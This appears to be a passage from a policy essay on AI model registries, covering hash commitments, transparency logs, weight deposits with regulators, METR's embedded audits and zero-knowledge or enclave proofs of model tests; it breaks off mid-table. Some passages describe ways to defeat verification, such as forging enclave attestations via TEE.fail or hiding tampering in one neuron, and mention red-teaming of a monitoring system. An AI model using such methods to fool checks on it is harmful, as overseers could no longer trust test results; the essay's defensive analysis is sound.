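When the ledger started in May, Anthropic wrote that with a hash "the finding's existence and commitment date can be proved". According to a copy of the ledger's introduction in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic published each hash immediately after an outside security firm had validated the finding. The more limited claim on the November page, that readers can check the details published later against the hashes, is more accurate.

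Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported on September 8 that hashes had been added to the ledger in only two bulk updates since May. He also noticed that the dates when findings had supposedly become public didn't match the days they appeared. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, so 4,613 of the 7,349 listed in November, or 63 percent, first appeared after that count. The public ledger provides no evidence of an earlier date for those entries.

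Anthropic's page doesn't list any outside log, timestamp service or witness that holds the hashes, and there seems to be none. Someone may have saved copies privately. The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the headline figures of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 projects to a public security mailing list. His message is good evidence of what the page showed on May 23, but these totals don't identify any particular hash.

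Anthropic publishes a checksum, a SHA-3-512 hash of the data behind each version of the page. Readers can use it to check that the page agrees with the downloadable data, but both come from Anthropic. The checksum doesn't show that November's ledger contains everything in October's. To find out, a reader would have to save both versions and compare them line by line.

This would be easy to improve. If Anthropic sent each new checksum to an outside log, one 64-byte value would date all 7,349 entries. If it also arranged the entries as a Merkle tree, anyone could use at most 13 other hashes to prove that a particular hash was in the ledger, and could check that no entries had disappeared since the last update.

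### What unopened hashes are worth

In April several critics objected that the public could learn almost nothing from the hashes. Maxim AI's *The Receipts Are Real, but So Is the Playbook* (2026) pointed out that the hashed files could be empty, which Carlini and colleagues had already said in a footnote. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that the public had seen only a selection of successes. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argued that withholding the model kept experts from validating the company's claims.

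Anyone can rule out empty files, because the SHA-3-224 hash of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342 and none of the 15 values does. But a file containing one line of nonsense would produce a hash that looks like any other, so the objection stands.

Carlini and colleagues reply that the hashes let them show later that they had the files in April. That is true, and once a file is open, security experts can read it and test the flaw, and the company can't substitute a better report for the one it committed to. But this depends on the company opening the files on time. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings in June that were past the 90-day window and still closed. He also found the policy hard to interpret, since it allowed extensions and a 45-day wait after a patch. A registry should print the due date in the public record, because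 outsiders can't tell that a file is late if they can't work out when it is due.

The wait before disclosure should now be shorter. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest.

The ledger's best feature is probably that withdrawn entries stay visible. Otherwise, a company could commit to a thousand doubtful findings, open the hundred that turned out well and delete the others. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,670 duplicates in the November ledger, together more than a quarter of the total. VulnCheck could count them only because they were still in the ledger. It used the figures to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent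 of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The claim may still be correct, because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a known bug as real.

If a developer commits to ten test reports on a model and later reveals one, the registry should let readers see that the other nine exist. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its ledger, and a transparency log would let outsiders check that it keeps this promise.

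### Who should run a registry's log

| Operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | It can require developers to file, reject junk and answer for mistakes in court | It could backdate entries or show a split view if nobody outside is watching |
| Several bodies together | A false entry requires several of them to cooperate, and rival governments don't have to trust each other's clocks | They have to agree on rules and costs, and a dispute could stop new entries |
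| A public blockchain | Many independent computers maintain it, so no single body can rewrite it, and it would outlast the registry | Anyone can post to it, postings usually cost a fee, and nobody can remove a mistake |

Researchers have proposed blockchains for this kind of record. The system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) collects records about a model in a Merkle tree and puts only the root on the chain. In *A2-DIDM* (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2024), the developer posts commitments during training to the changes between successive saved versions of the weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that the changes followed set rules. The chain's timestamps make it harder for someone who copied the model to claim that they owned it first. Xie and colleagues assume that no attacker controls most of the chain's computing power, which is a safer assumption for a large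 chain than a small one.

Readers can't tell from a blockchain alone which postings are official. Someone, who would normally be the regulator, still has to confirm that a value came from the real developer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also lists it as a misconception that recording a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy.

Several bodies could each run a log and require developers to file in at least two. This is simple, but readers would have several lists to search. The bodies could instead run one log together and add an entry only when most of them agree. A shared log would suit an international registry, because neither the United States nor China would accept one that the other controlled.

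For a national registry, the best arrangement is probably a log run by the regulator and checked by independent witnesses, such as a university, a foreign regulator, an auditors' association and a newspaper. The regulator would keep its legal powers but lose most of its ability to cheat. The regulator could also post the log's root on a large public blockchain once a day. The number of postings wouldn't depend on how many models developers registered, and the record would survive even if the government closed the registry.

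The regulator should also plan for mistakes, because a log that nobody can edit will preserve them. An official may paste a confidential list of suppliers into a public record. If the log holds only a salted hash of each record, and the readable text is in an ordinary database, the regulator can delete the text and its salt and leave the hash in place. People who have already copied the text will still have it, but the regulator will no longer be publishing it.

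## Giving the confidential file to a regulator or auditor

A public log fixes the root and its date, but a regulator learns nothing about the model until somebody outside the developer sees the file. The developer can give the regulator a full copy, or an encrypted copy whose key several holders share. It can also keep the file and let officials inspect it on the developer's premises, or load it into an enclave, where the regulator or auditor can run tests on the file but nobody can copy it out.

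| Arrangement | Who could steal or leak the file | What the recipient can test | Main cost | If the developer closes or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Staff of the developer or the regulator, and anyone who breaks into either | Anything, without the developer watching | A secure site, vetted staff and hardware to run the model | The regulator still has the file |
| Encrypted copy, split key | The developer's staff, or enough key holders acting together | Nothing until the holders open it | Storage is cheap, but the holders must guard their shares for years | The holders can open the file without the developer |
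| Inspection on the premises | The developer's staff. An inspector could leak notes | Whatever the agreed rules allow, including safeguards in daily use | Skilled people's time | The inspectors keep only their notes and receipt |
| Enclave | The developer's staff, and anyone who exploits a flaw in the processor or the approved code | Only tests that both sides approved | Special hardware and code review | Access ends when the operator switches the machine off |

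### How the four work in practice

With a full copy, the regulator's staff can check whether retraining the model removes its safeguards, without the developer learning which tests they ran. Makers of certified voting systems in the US already deposit their software with a federal agency, but a large language model takes far more equipment to run. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has 2 TB of weights, which would require at least eleven processors with 192 GB of memory each. In practice, the regulator would need two large servers, probably costing several hundred thousand dollars each, and engineers who know how to use them.

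Developers can split a key using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 1, 6 and 0, and each holder gets one. Any two holders can find the line through their points, and its value at x = 0 is the key. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that holder's point. Using a curve with more terms raises the number of holders needed.

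Suppose five bodies hold shares, any three can recover the key, and each has a 5 percent chance of having its share stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get three or more shares is about 0.12 percent, and they would still need the encrypted copy. If accidental losses are also independent and equally likely, the chance of losing three or more shares that way is the same. Both chances would be much higher if all five bodies kept their shares with the same cloud company.

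A regulator can't recompute the root from encrypted data, so a developer could deposit 2 TB of random data undetected. To prevent this, an inspector can recompute the root at the developer's office, watch the encryption and record a hash of the encrypted copy. If the developer encrypts each of the 30,000 chunks with a separate key, the holders of the key shares can also open a random chunk every year to check that the deposit still works. Each holder's key shares would take less than 1 MB. When the holders open the whole copy, they should use a computer with no network connection, because somebody then has the full weights.

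Inspection needs people more than equipment. The best recent example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff for METR's autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Inspectors can also test things that no deposited copy contains. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that they could not have found from the weights alone.

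An enclave suits tests that the auditor can write down in advance, such as the exchange of encrypted weights and questions in AVERI's trial with Google. It suits open-ended investigation less well, because an auditor who notices something odd has to write new code and wait for the developer to approve it.

A regulator probably needs its own copies of most documents, but for most models it needs only access to the weights. For the few models whose loss would matter to public safety, it could also get an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key split among several parties, because inspection and enclaves don't help once the developer has gone bankrupt and its creditors have sold the servers.

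### Receiving the file

The same procedure works for all four arrangements, with small changes.

1. The official takes the root from the public log, with its inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, before meeting the developer. A root on a slip of paper from the developer proves nothing.
2. The developer hands over the file and salts, or opens them for inspection. A courier can carry a copy on encrypted drives, with the password sent separately.
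3. The official checks the list of items and file sizes against the manifest, then recomputes every leaf and the root. On the developer's premises, a doctored program could simply print the expected value. The regulator can bring its own computer and leave it on the site after the visit, so that no weights go out of the door. In an enclave, the official relies on an attestation that the approved hashing code ran on the file.
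4. The official compares the two roots. If they differ, the official accepts nothing as the registered file until the developer has explained the difference.
5. The official starts the model from the listed items only and tries a few prompts, in case the manifest has left out a component.
6. Both sides sign a receipt with the log entry's number, the root, the date, the hashing software's version and the names of everyone who had access. The receipt also lists which items the official copied, which the official only read, and when the regulator will destroy its copies.
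7. The official adds a list of what nobody outside the company saw. A salted hash of the whole receipt goes into the public log.

People are likely to skip the last step, because it records the limits of their own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) includes such a record. It names the non-public evidence behind an Anthropic risk report, including internal research tests and a staff survey, and states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A regulator's list should also name every request that the developer declined. If the developer later produces a worrying document covered by one of those requests, nobody can claim that the official approved it.

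### A second target for thieves

Developers object to depositing weights because each copy is another that thieves could steal. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given period, and the regulator has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, giving the regulator a copy raises the total risk from 10 to 14.5 percent. If three auditors with the same 5 percent risk also hold copies, the total is about 27 percent. Each copy adds risk even when the recipient is more careful than the developer, so a registry shouldn't hand out copies freely.

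The developers' own security is far from perfect. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND described 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights and defined five levels of security. It judged that no company could yet reach the fifth, which is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) expects that companies may need government help to reach it. He suggests that a developer tell the public only whether its security meets its commitments, and give its home government its RAND level and the details of its security. Those details would also help a thief, so the regulator has to protect them even if it never holds any weights.

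Hackers have stolen confidential filings from government agencies. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and copied unpublished earnings reports. The commission alleged in 2019 that traders had made at least $4.1 million using the stolen reports. In December 2020 hackers obtained documents on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some of the material appeared online, and the agency found that the leakers had altered some of the correspondence. If the agency had published a cryptographic commitment to each document beforehand, it could have proved which versions were false, but only by revealing the originals.

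A closer parallel is the online tool through which American chemical plants filed their security plans with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An intruder gained access to it in January 2024. CISA had encrypted the data and found no sign that the intruder had taken any, but it still had to warn the companies that their vulnerability assessments and site plans might have been exposed.

Attackers also target auditors. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers, possibly the same ones, probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information. It described both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending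 on security.

None of these attackers took model weights, which are much harder to move than documents. Copying 2 TB of weights takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but six months if the regulator limits all outgoing traffic from the storage room to one megabit per second. A thief who first compressed the weights to 500 GB would still need about 46 days, which gives the guards time to notice. But a 20 MB file of dangerous transcripts would get through in under three minutes, so the limit does almost nothing to protect the rest of the confidential file.

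### Access without possession

Most checks don't require the regulator to hold a copy of the file. An official can recompute the root, put test questions to the model, read transcripts and interview staff while the weights stay where they are. Governments already work this way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing of the company's systems by the American and British government AI institutes. A regulator needs its own copy mainly for tests that the developer mustn't observe, for retraining experiments that take weeks, and for cases where the developer has disappeared or refuses access.

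That last case is the weak point of voluntary access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave two reasons for sharing evidence with evaluators but not with everyone: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also noted, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

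OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all organisations that study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A commitment would help readers when a report is delayed. Suppose an assessor finishes a critical report on 1 March and puts a salted root of its paragraphs in a public log that day. If OpenAI asks for time and the report appears on 20 April, readers can see how long the delay lasted. If the assessor also releases the salts of the published paragraphs, readers can check that nobody softened those paragraphs during the delay.

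Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and that under the rules for financial auditors it would probably have to step aside. METR has disclosed such ties. According to Bot Mutiny, it also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work.

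These objections apply most strongly to a system that relies only on auditors. McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to run the registry directly and outsource very little. A regulator could still hire auditors for their skills, but the law would have to guarantee the auditors' access so that a company couldn't end an awkward inquiry by cancelling a contract.

### What METR saw and readers did not

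The clearest test of the current arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the research. Its evidence included internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

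Anthropic had described narrow redactions in October, but it could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to keep competitors from using the details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

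METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

METR's summary of the redactions mentions no cryptographic commitment to the evidence, though one would have been easy to add. Anthropic could have exported a frozen copy of the data for each row of the table. The two organisations could then have salted and hashed the copies, and METR could have printed the root in its report and sent it to a public log. Competitors could learn nothing from a salted root, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions would not have applied to it.

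Suppose Congress then demands the evidence in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) has already suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. The company hands over a spreadsheet of intermediate measures, and congressional staff recompute its leaf and the path to the root. If the result matches the value from November 5, they have the spreadsheet that METR saw, and they can ask another specialist to repeat METR's analysis on the same numbers. Without the commitment, they would have to compare the spreadsheet with METR's own copy, and METR may not have one if it read the data on Anthropic's computers.

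The commitment would not show that the numbers were right. It also could not show what an interviewee meant, because METR could commit only to its notes or a recording.

It would also not cover evidence outside the tree. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The public knows about that gap only from METR's account.

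A related case shows that an auditor who can speak publicly is much more useful than a hash. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

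The public learned that the two versions differed in tone because METR had read the private report and was free to describe it. A hash of the private report could not have revealed the difference. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also compared the redactions with the original text and assessed them on four criteria, including their scope. A regulator could routinely make the same comparison when it receives a redacted document.

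Some researchers think trusted readers are not enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how AI systems might escape human control is too young for auditing in the usual sense. There are no settled measurement methods, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Experts therefore have to debate the evidence publicly before anyone can set standards. If she is right, a committed file that one auditor has read is a poor substitute for a published one, at least where the auditor's conclusion rests on judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

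### Bills that would require developers to hand over weights

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the federal government a legal right to confidential model details. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to give the department whatever the programme needed, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

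The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Supporters of the bill can point to everything that went unseen at Anthropic. A company could not refuse a request or stop an awkward check partway through. Government testers could also retrain a model to look for hidden abilities, without the developer choosing the conditions. The Department of Energy has long experience handling secrets because it is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and its laboratories have some of the computers the tests would require.

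Opponents can answer that even this department has been hacked. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into systems at its nuclear weapons agency, although the department reported minimal damage and no known loss of classified information. A store with the weights of every leading American model would be a far more valuable target than any one company's. Some also fear that a government might use the copies for more than testing. The bill would have the department draw up options for Congress on superintelligent AI, and these could include nationalisation.

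Much of the dispute comes from the duty to "provide" the weights. The European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The American bill could similarly require developers to make the weights available for testing at a place of their choice, with the same daily fine for refusal. The department could then ask for an encrypted deposit with a split key only where it had a specific reason to fear that the developer would close or stop cooperating. Either way, the bill should require a public commitment before the testers arrive. Otherwise a developer could give the department a well-behaved model and sell its customers a different one.

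## Proving facts about a model that stays hidden

An auditor who has read the confidential file can describe it to the public, but the public has to trust the auditor. The developer can let people check some claims about a committed model for themselves in two ways. It can publish a zero-knowledge proof of a test's result, which anyone can verify with ordinary software and without trusting the developer's hardware, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test. Or it can run the test inside an enclave, whose processor signs a statement of which program ran. This adds little computing, but people have to trust the company that made the chip.

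### How a proof works

To prove the result of a calculation, the developer records every intermediate value and encodes the record as a polynomial, so that a certain equation holds everywhere only if every step was right. The developer commits to the polynomial, and the checker tests the equation at a random point.

Checking the polynomials at one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. If d is one million and the checker chooses at random among 10^37 points, a false result has about one chance in 10^31 of passing. In practice a hash function picks the point, so the developer can publish a single proof that people can check at any time. The developer also mixes random values into everything it reveals. Without them the proof would still be convincing, but it would leak a little about the hidden data.

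Proofs about short facts take little computation. Suppose the public record gives a model's training compute as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and the exact figure is in the confidential file. The developer can prove that the figure and its salt produce one of the leaves of the Merkle tree, that 15 levels of hashing lead from this leaf to the public root, and that the figure is inside the range. With SHA-256, this requires hashing 31 blocks of data, which takes fewer than 800,000 steps in the proof, and an ordinary computer could probably finish in under a minute. The proof applies only to the figure the developer recorded, which may be false.

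### ZKAudit

Claims about the weights and the training data take much more work to prove. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for this, ZKAudit, and sets out the whole procedure.

1. The developer commits to each item of training data separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the items, because a developer who chose the order could use it to influence the result.
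3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of data it proves that it calculated the model's answers, the errors and the resulting changes to the weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Later, somebody sends an audit question in the form of a program that takes the data and weights as inputs. The developer runs the program and publishes its output, with a proof that it ran on the committed data and weights.

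The proof of training would help an illustrator find out whether a model learned from her drawings. Under ZKAudit, a developer that trained on her drawings but left them out of the committed data could not prove that training on that data produced the weights. Once a developer had given that proof, she could ask for a program that compares every committed image with hers. But if training started from a public model, the proof doesn't cover the data behind that model, which might include her drawings.

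ZKAudit hides the weights and the data, but it reveals the number of data items and the architecture, which many developers would rather show only to inspectors. Its answers also reveal whatever information people request. A program could print the training data, for example, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a developer to refuse such a request. A series of harmless-looking questions can also expose confidential data, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one value among 1,000. A registry should therefore decide which questions people may ask, and how many.

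Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used two kinds of small model, a simple film recommender and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones. For the largest classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

Precision matters because these proofs work in whole numbers. Training changes each weight by a tiny amount, and a system that always rounds down loses much of the change. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded in this way, the developer shows that

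2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 7 ÷ 2, the left side is 16 and 2c is 4, so the rounded quotient b is 4 and the remainder r is 0. Rounding down would have given 3. On a standard set of images, rounding to the nearest whole number instead of down raised one small classifier's accuracy from 59.1 to 70.4 percent. After training on photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the provable models had accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of models trained with ordinary arithmetic.

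Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the costs from cloud prices. Proving the training of an image classifier cost as little as $282 if the developer would accept a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. To check whether a recommender was hiding a film, they estimated the film's rank from random samples. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while 1 point took 14,979 samples and $10.59. Comparing a copyright holder's work with 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it required training the recommender twice to see how a change would have affected its recommendations.

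### Larger models

Proofs of training are still impractical for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving two months of training would take more than 160 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also stops at 13 billion parameters, and it calculates proving times by adding up separate measurements for each kind of operation, made on artificial data.

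A registry would more often want proof of a test result, which requires the developer only to run the finished model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to combine proofs of a model's answers into a certificate for its score on a whole test. Anyone can check the certificate without access to the weights.

The computation needed to prove an answer has fallen quickly. In 2024, the leading system for language models took close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve on November 2, the system used for the largest model proved so far. That model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion of them for any one token, which reduces the computation needed.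 FlashProve hides the weights, and each proof is about 18.8 MB.

These details come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which compares FlashProve with a rival system that Solberg built. On one H100, a common data-centre processor, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default it proves only the token that follows each window, which suits multiple-choice questions. At that speed, a test of 10,000 such questions, each filling a window, would take about 26 hours on one H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times a normal run of the model.

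Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a complete reply, including how the model chose each word and where it stopped. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a request of 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one processor and costs 6.4 cents. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 would reveal them all. Sable is therefore best suited to models that people can already download.

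Both systems prove facts about a whole-number version of the model. Normal inference uses rounded decimals, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the processor adds the terms, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Converting the model changes its behaviour somewhat. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3 percent of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. A developer using such a proof should list the whole-number version in its manifest and sell that version to customers, so that the certificate describes the model they actually use.

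It must also connect the proof to the registry's root, usually through a second commitment that suits the proof system.

Proofs can also have bugs. They typically compare remainders after division by a large prime number. If the prime were 11, then 3 × 4 would leave a remainder of 1, and a proof that checked only remainders would accept 1 as the product. Solberg prevents this by limiting the size of every value in the calculation. FlashProve goes further and gives computer-checked proofs that its protocol is sound and hides the weights, but it tests the programs that run the protocol without proving them correct.

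### Checking random paths

Checking only part of the calculation can reduce the computation a proof requires. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that does this by following random paths through the network.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. The developer has already committed to the weights, and when the model answers a question, the developer also commits to the value of every neuron. The checker then picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the developer reveals its value, its weights and its inputs. Suppose the inputs are 4, 1 and 1.5, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. The value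 should be 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, so if the developer committed to 5, the check fails. If the check passes, the checker randomly picks one of the three neurons that supplied the inputs and checks it the same way, working back layer by layer to the original question.

Checking isolated neurons didn't work as well. Two related models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a random check there would probably pass even if the developer had used the wrong model.

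For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with the 2024 system took 388 seconds on the same machine. Checking the new proof took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the 2024 system. The new proof was larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

The guarantee is much weaker than a full proof. The method aims to detect a developer that has used a model with clearly different behaviour, and in experiments it could tell a language model from its chat version. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values that would pass, and failed on every one of millions of paths. But they point out that a dishonest developer could concentrate the tampering in one neuron. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a random path has at most one chance in 4,096 of reaching that neuron, so the checker would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 percent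 chance of detecting the tampering. If each path added 3.4 MB, the proof would be about 42 GB, three times the size of the model.

The method also reveals the weights and values along each path, so the public can't use it on a secret model. It would suit an inspector who is allowed to see the weights and wants a quick check that a test used the right ones.

Other researchers keep the model secret and prove only a sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the developer proved only some of the layers, chosen by sampling. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, leaves the ordinary decimal arithmetic unchanged and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding. By default, this method is meant to catch a developer only if at least half of the computation is wrong. If half the blocks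 were wrong, 105 random samples would all miss them about once in 4 × 10^31 tries. The chance has to be that small because a developer could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the errors. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all. Catching a developer that gets a tenth of the computation wrong would take 2,073 samples in all. The fastest version has produced a complete proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, in 450 seconds, and Song has not yet finished the argument that this version reveals nothing.

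### Enclaves and attested tests

The model runs inside an enclave almost as it would anywhere else. The maker of the processor installs a private key in it and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes it. On request, the processor signs an attestation that contains this hash and a short message from the program. Anyone can check the signature and certificate and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

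The attestation identifies the program but not the data that the program later reads, so a genuine test program could run on the wrong model. The program has to recompute the commitment itself to link the result to a registry entry.

1. The developer and auditor agree on a test program and publish its source code and hash. Outsiders can compile the code and check that they get the same hash.
2. The enclave starts the program, which creates a new encryption key. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor signs an attestation that includes the number and the key, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
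3. The developer encrypts the file and salts with that key and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the questions. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The program recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the public log. If they differ, it stops.
5. The program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers. The processor then signs a statement with the program's hash, the root, a hash of the questions and the score.

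AVERI's trial with Google had the same basic form. Developers have their own reasons to build such systems, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

In 2024 benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100, running a language model in an enclave slowed typical requests by less than about 7 percent, and large models by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving to and from the graphics processor. But those tests used a single processor. When a model needs two servers, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them, and every processor needs its own attestation.

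The weak point of attestation is the chip. Song notes that attestation shifts people's trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through indirect signals such as timing. Attestation also ties the test to particular graphics processors. In October 2025, researchers in the United States demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on enclaves from Intel and AMD. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they watched the data passing between a processor and its memory, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestations, which anyone could use to sign a false test result.

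The attack requires physical access to the machine. This is a bigger problem for a registry than for a customer who rents an enclave from a large cloud company, because the developer often owns the building, and it has the most to gain from a false result. The regulator could insist that tests take place in a data centre the developer doesn't control, or on chips from two makers. It should also put each attestation in the public log on the day of the test. If a key leaks in 2030, an attestation logged in 2027 is still good evidence, but one without an independent date could have been forged after the leak.

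### What is feasible for a 2 TB model

The model in the earlier example has one trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as the largest model anyone has covered with a full proof. Suppose a test of 10,000 short questions takes an hour on two servers with eight processors each, and each processor costs $5 an hour. An ordinary run would cost $80, and a run in an enclave with a 7 percent slowdown would cost about $86. If FlashProve's overhead were the same for a larger model, a proof would take 1,120 to 1,520 processor-hours and cost $5,600 to $7,600. That is expensive for one test but a very small amount compared with the cost of training the model.

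| Task | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
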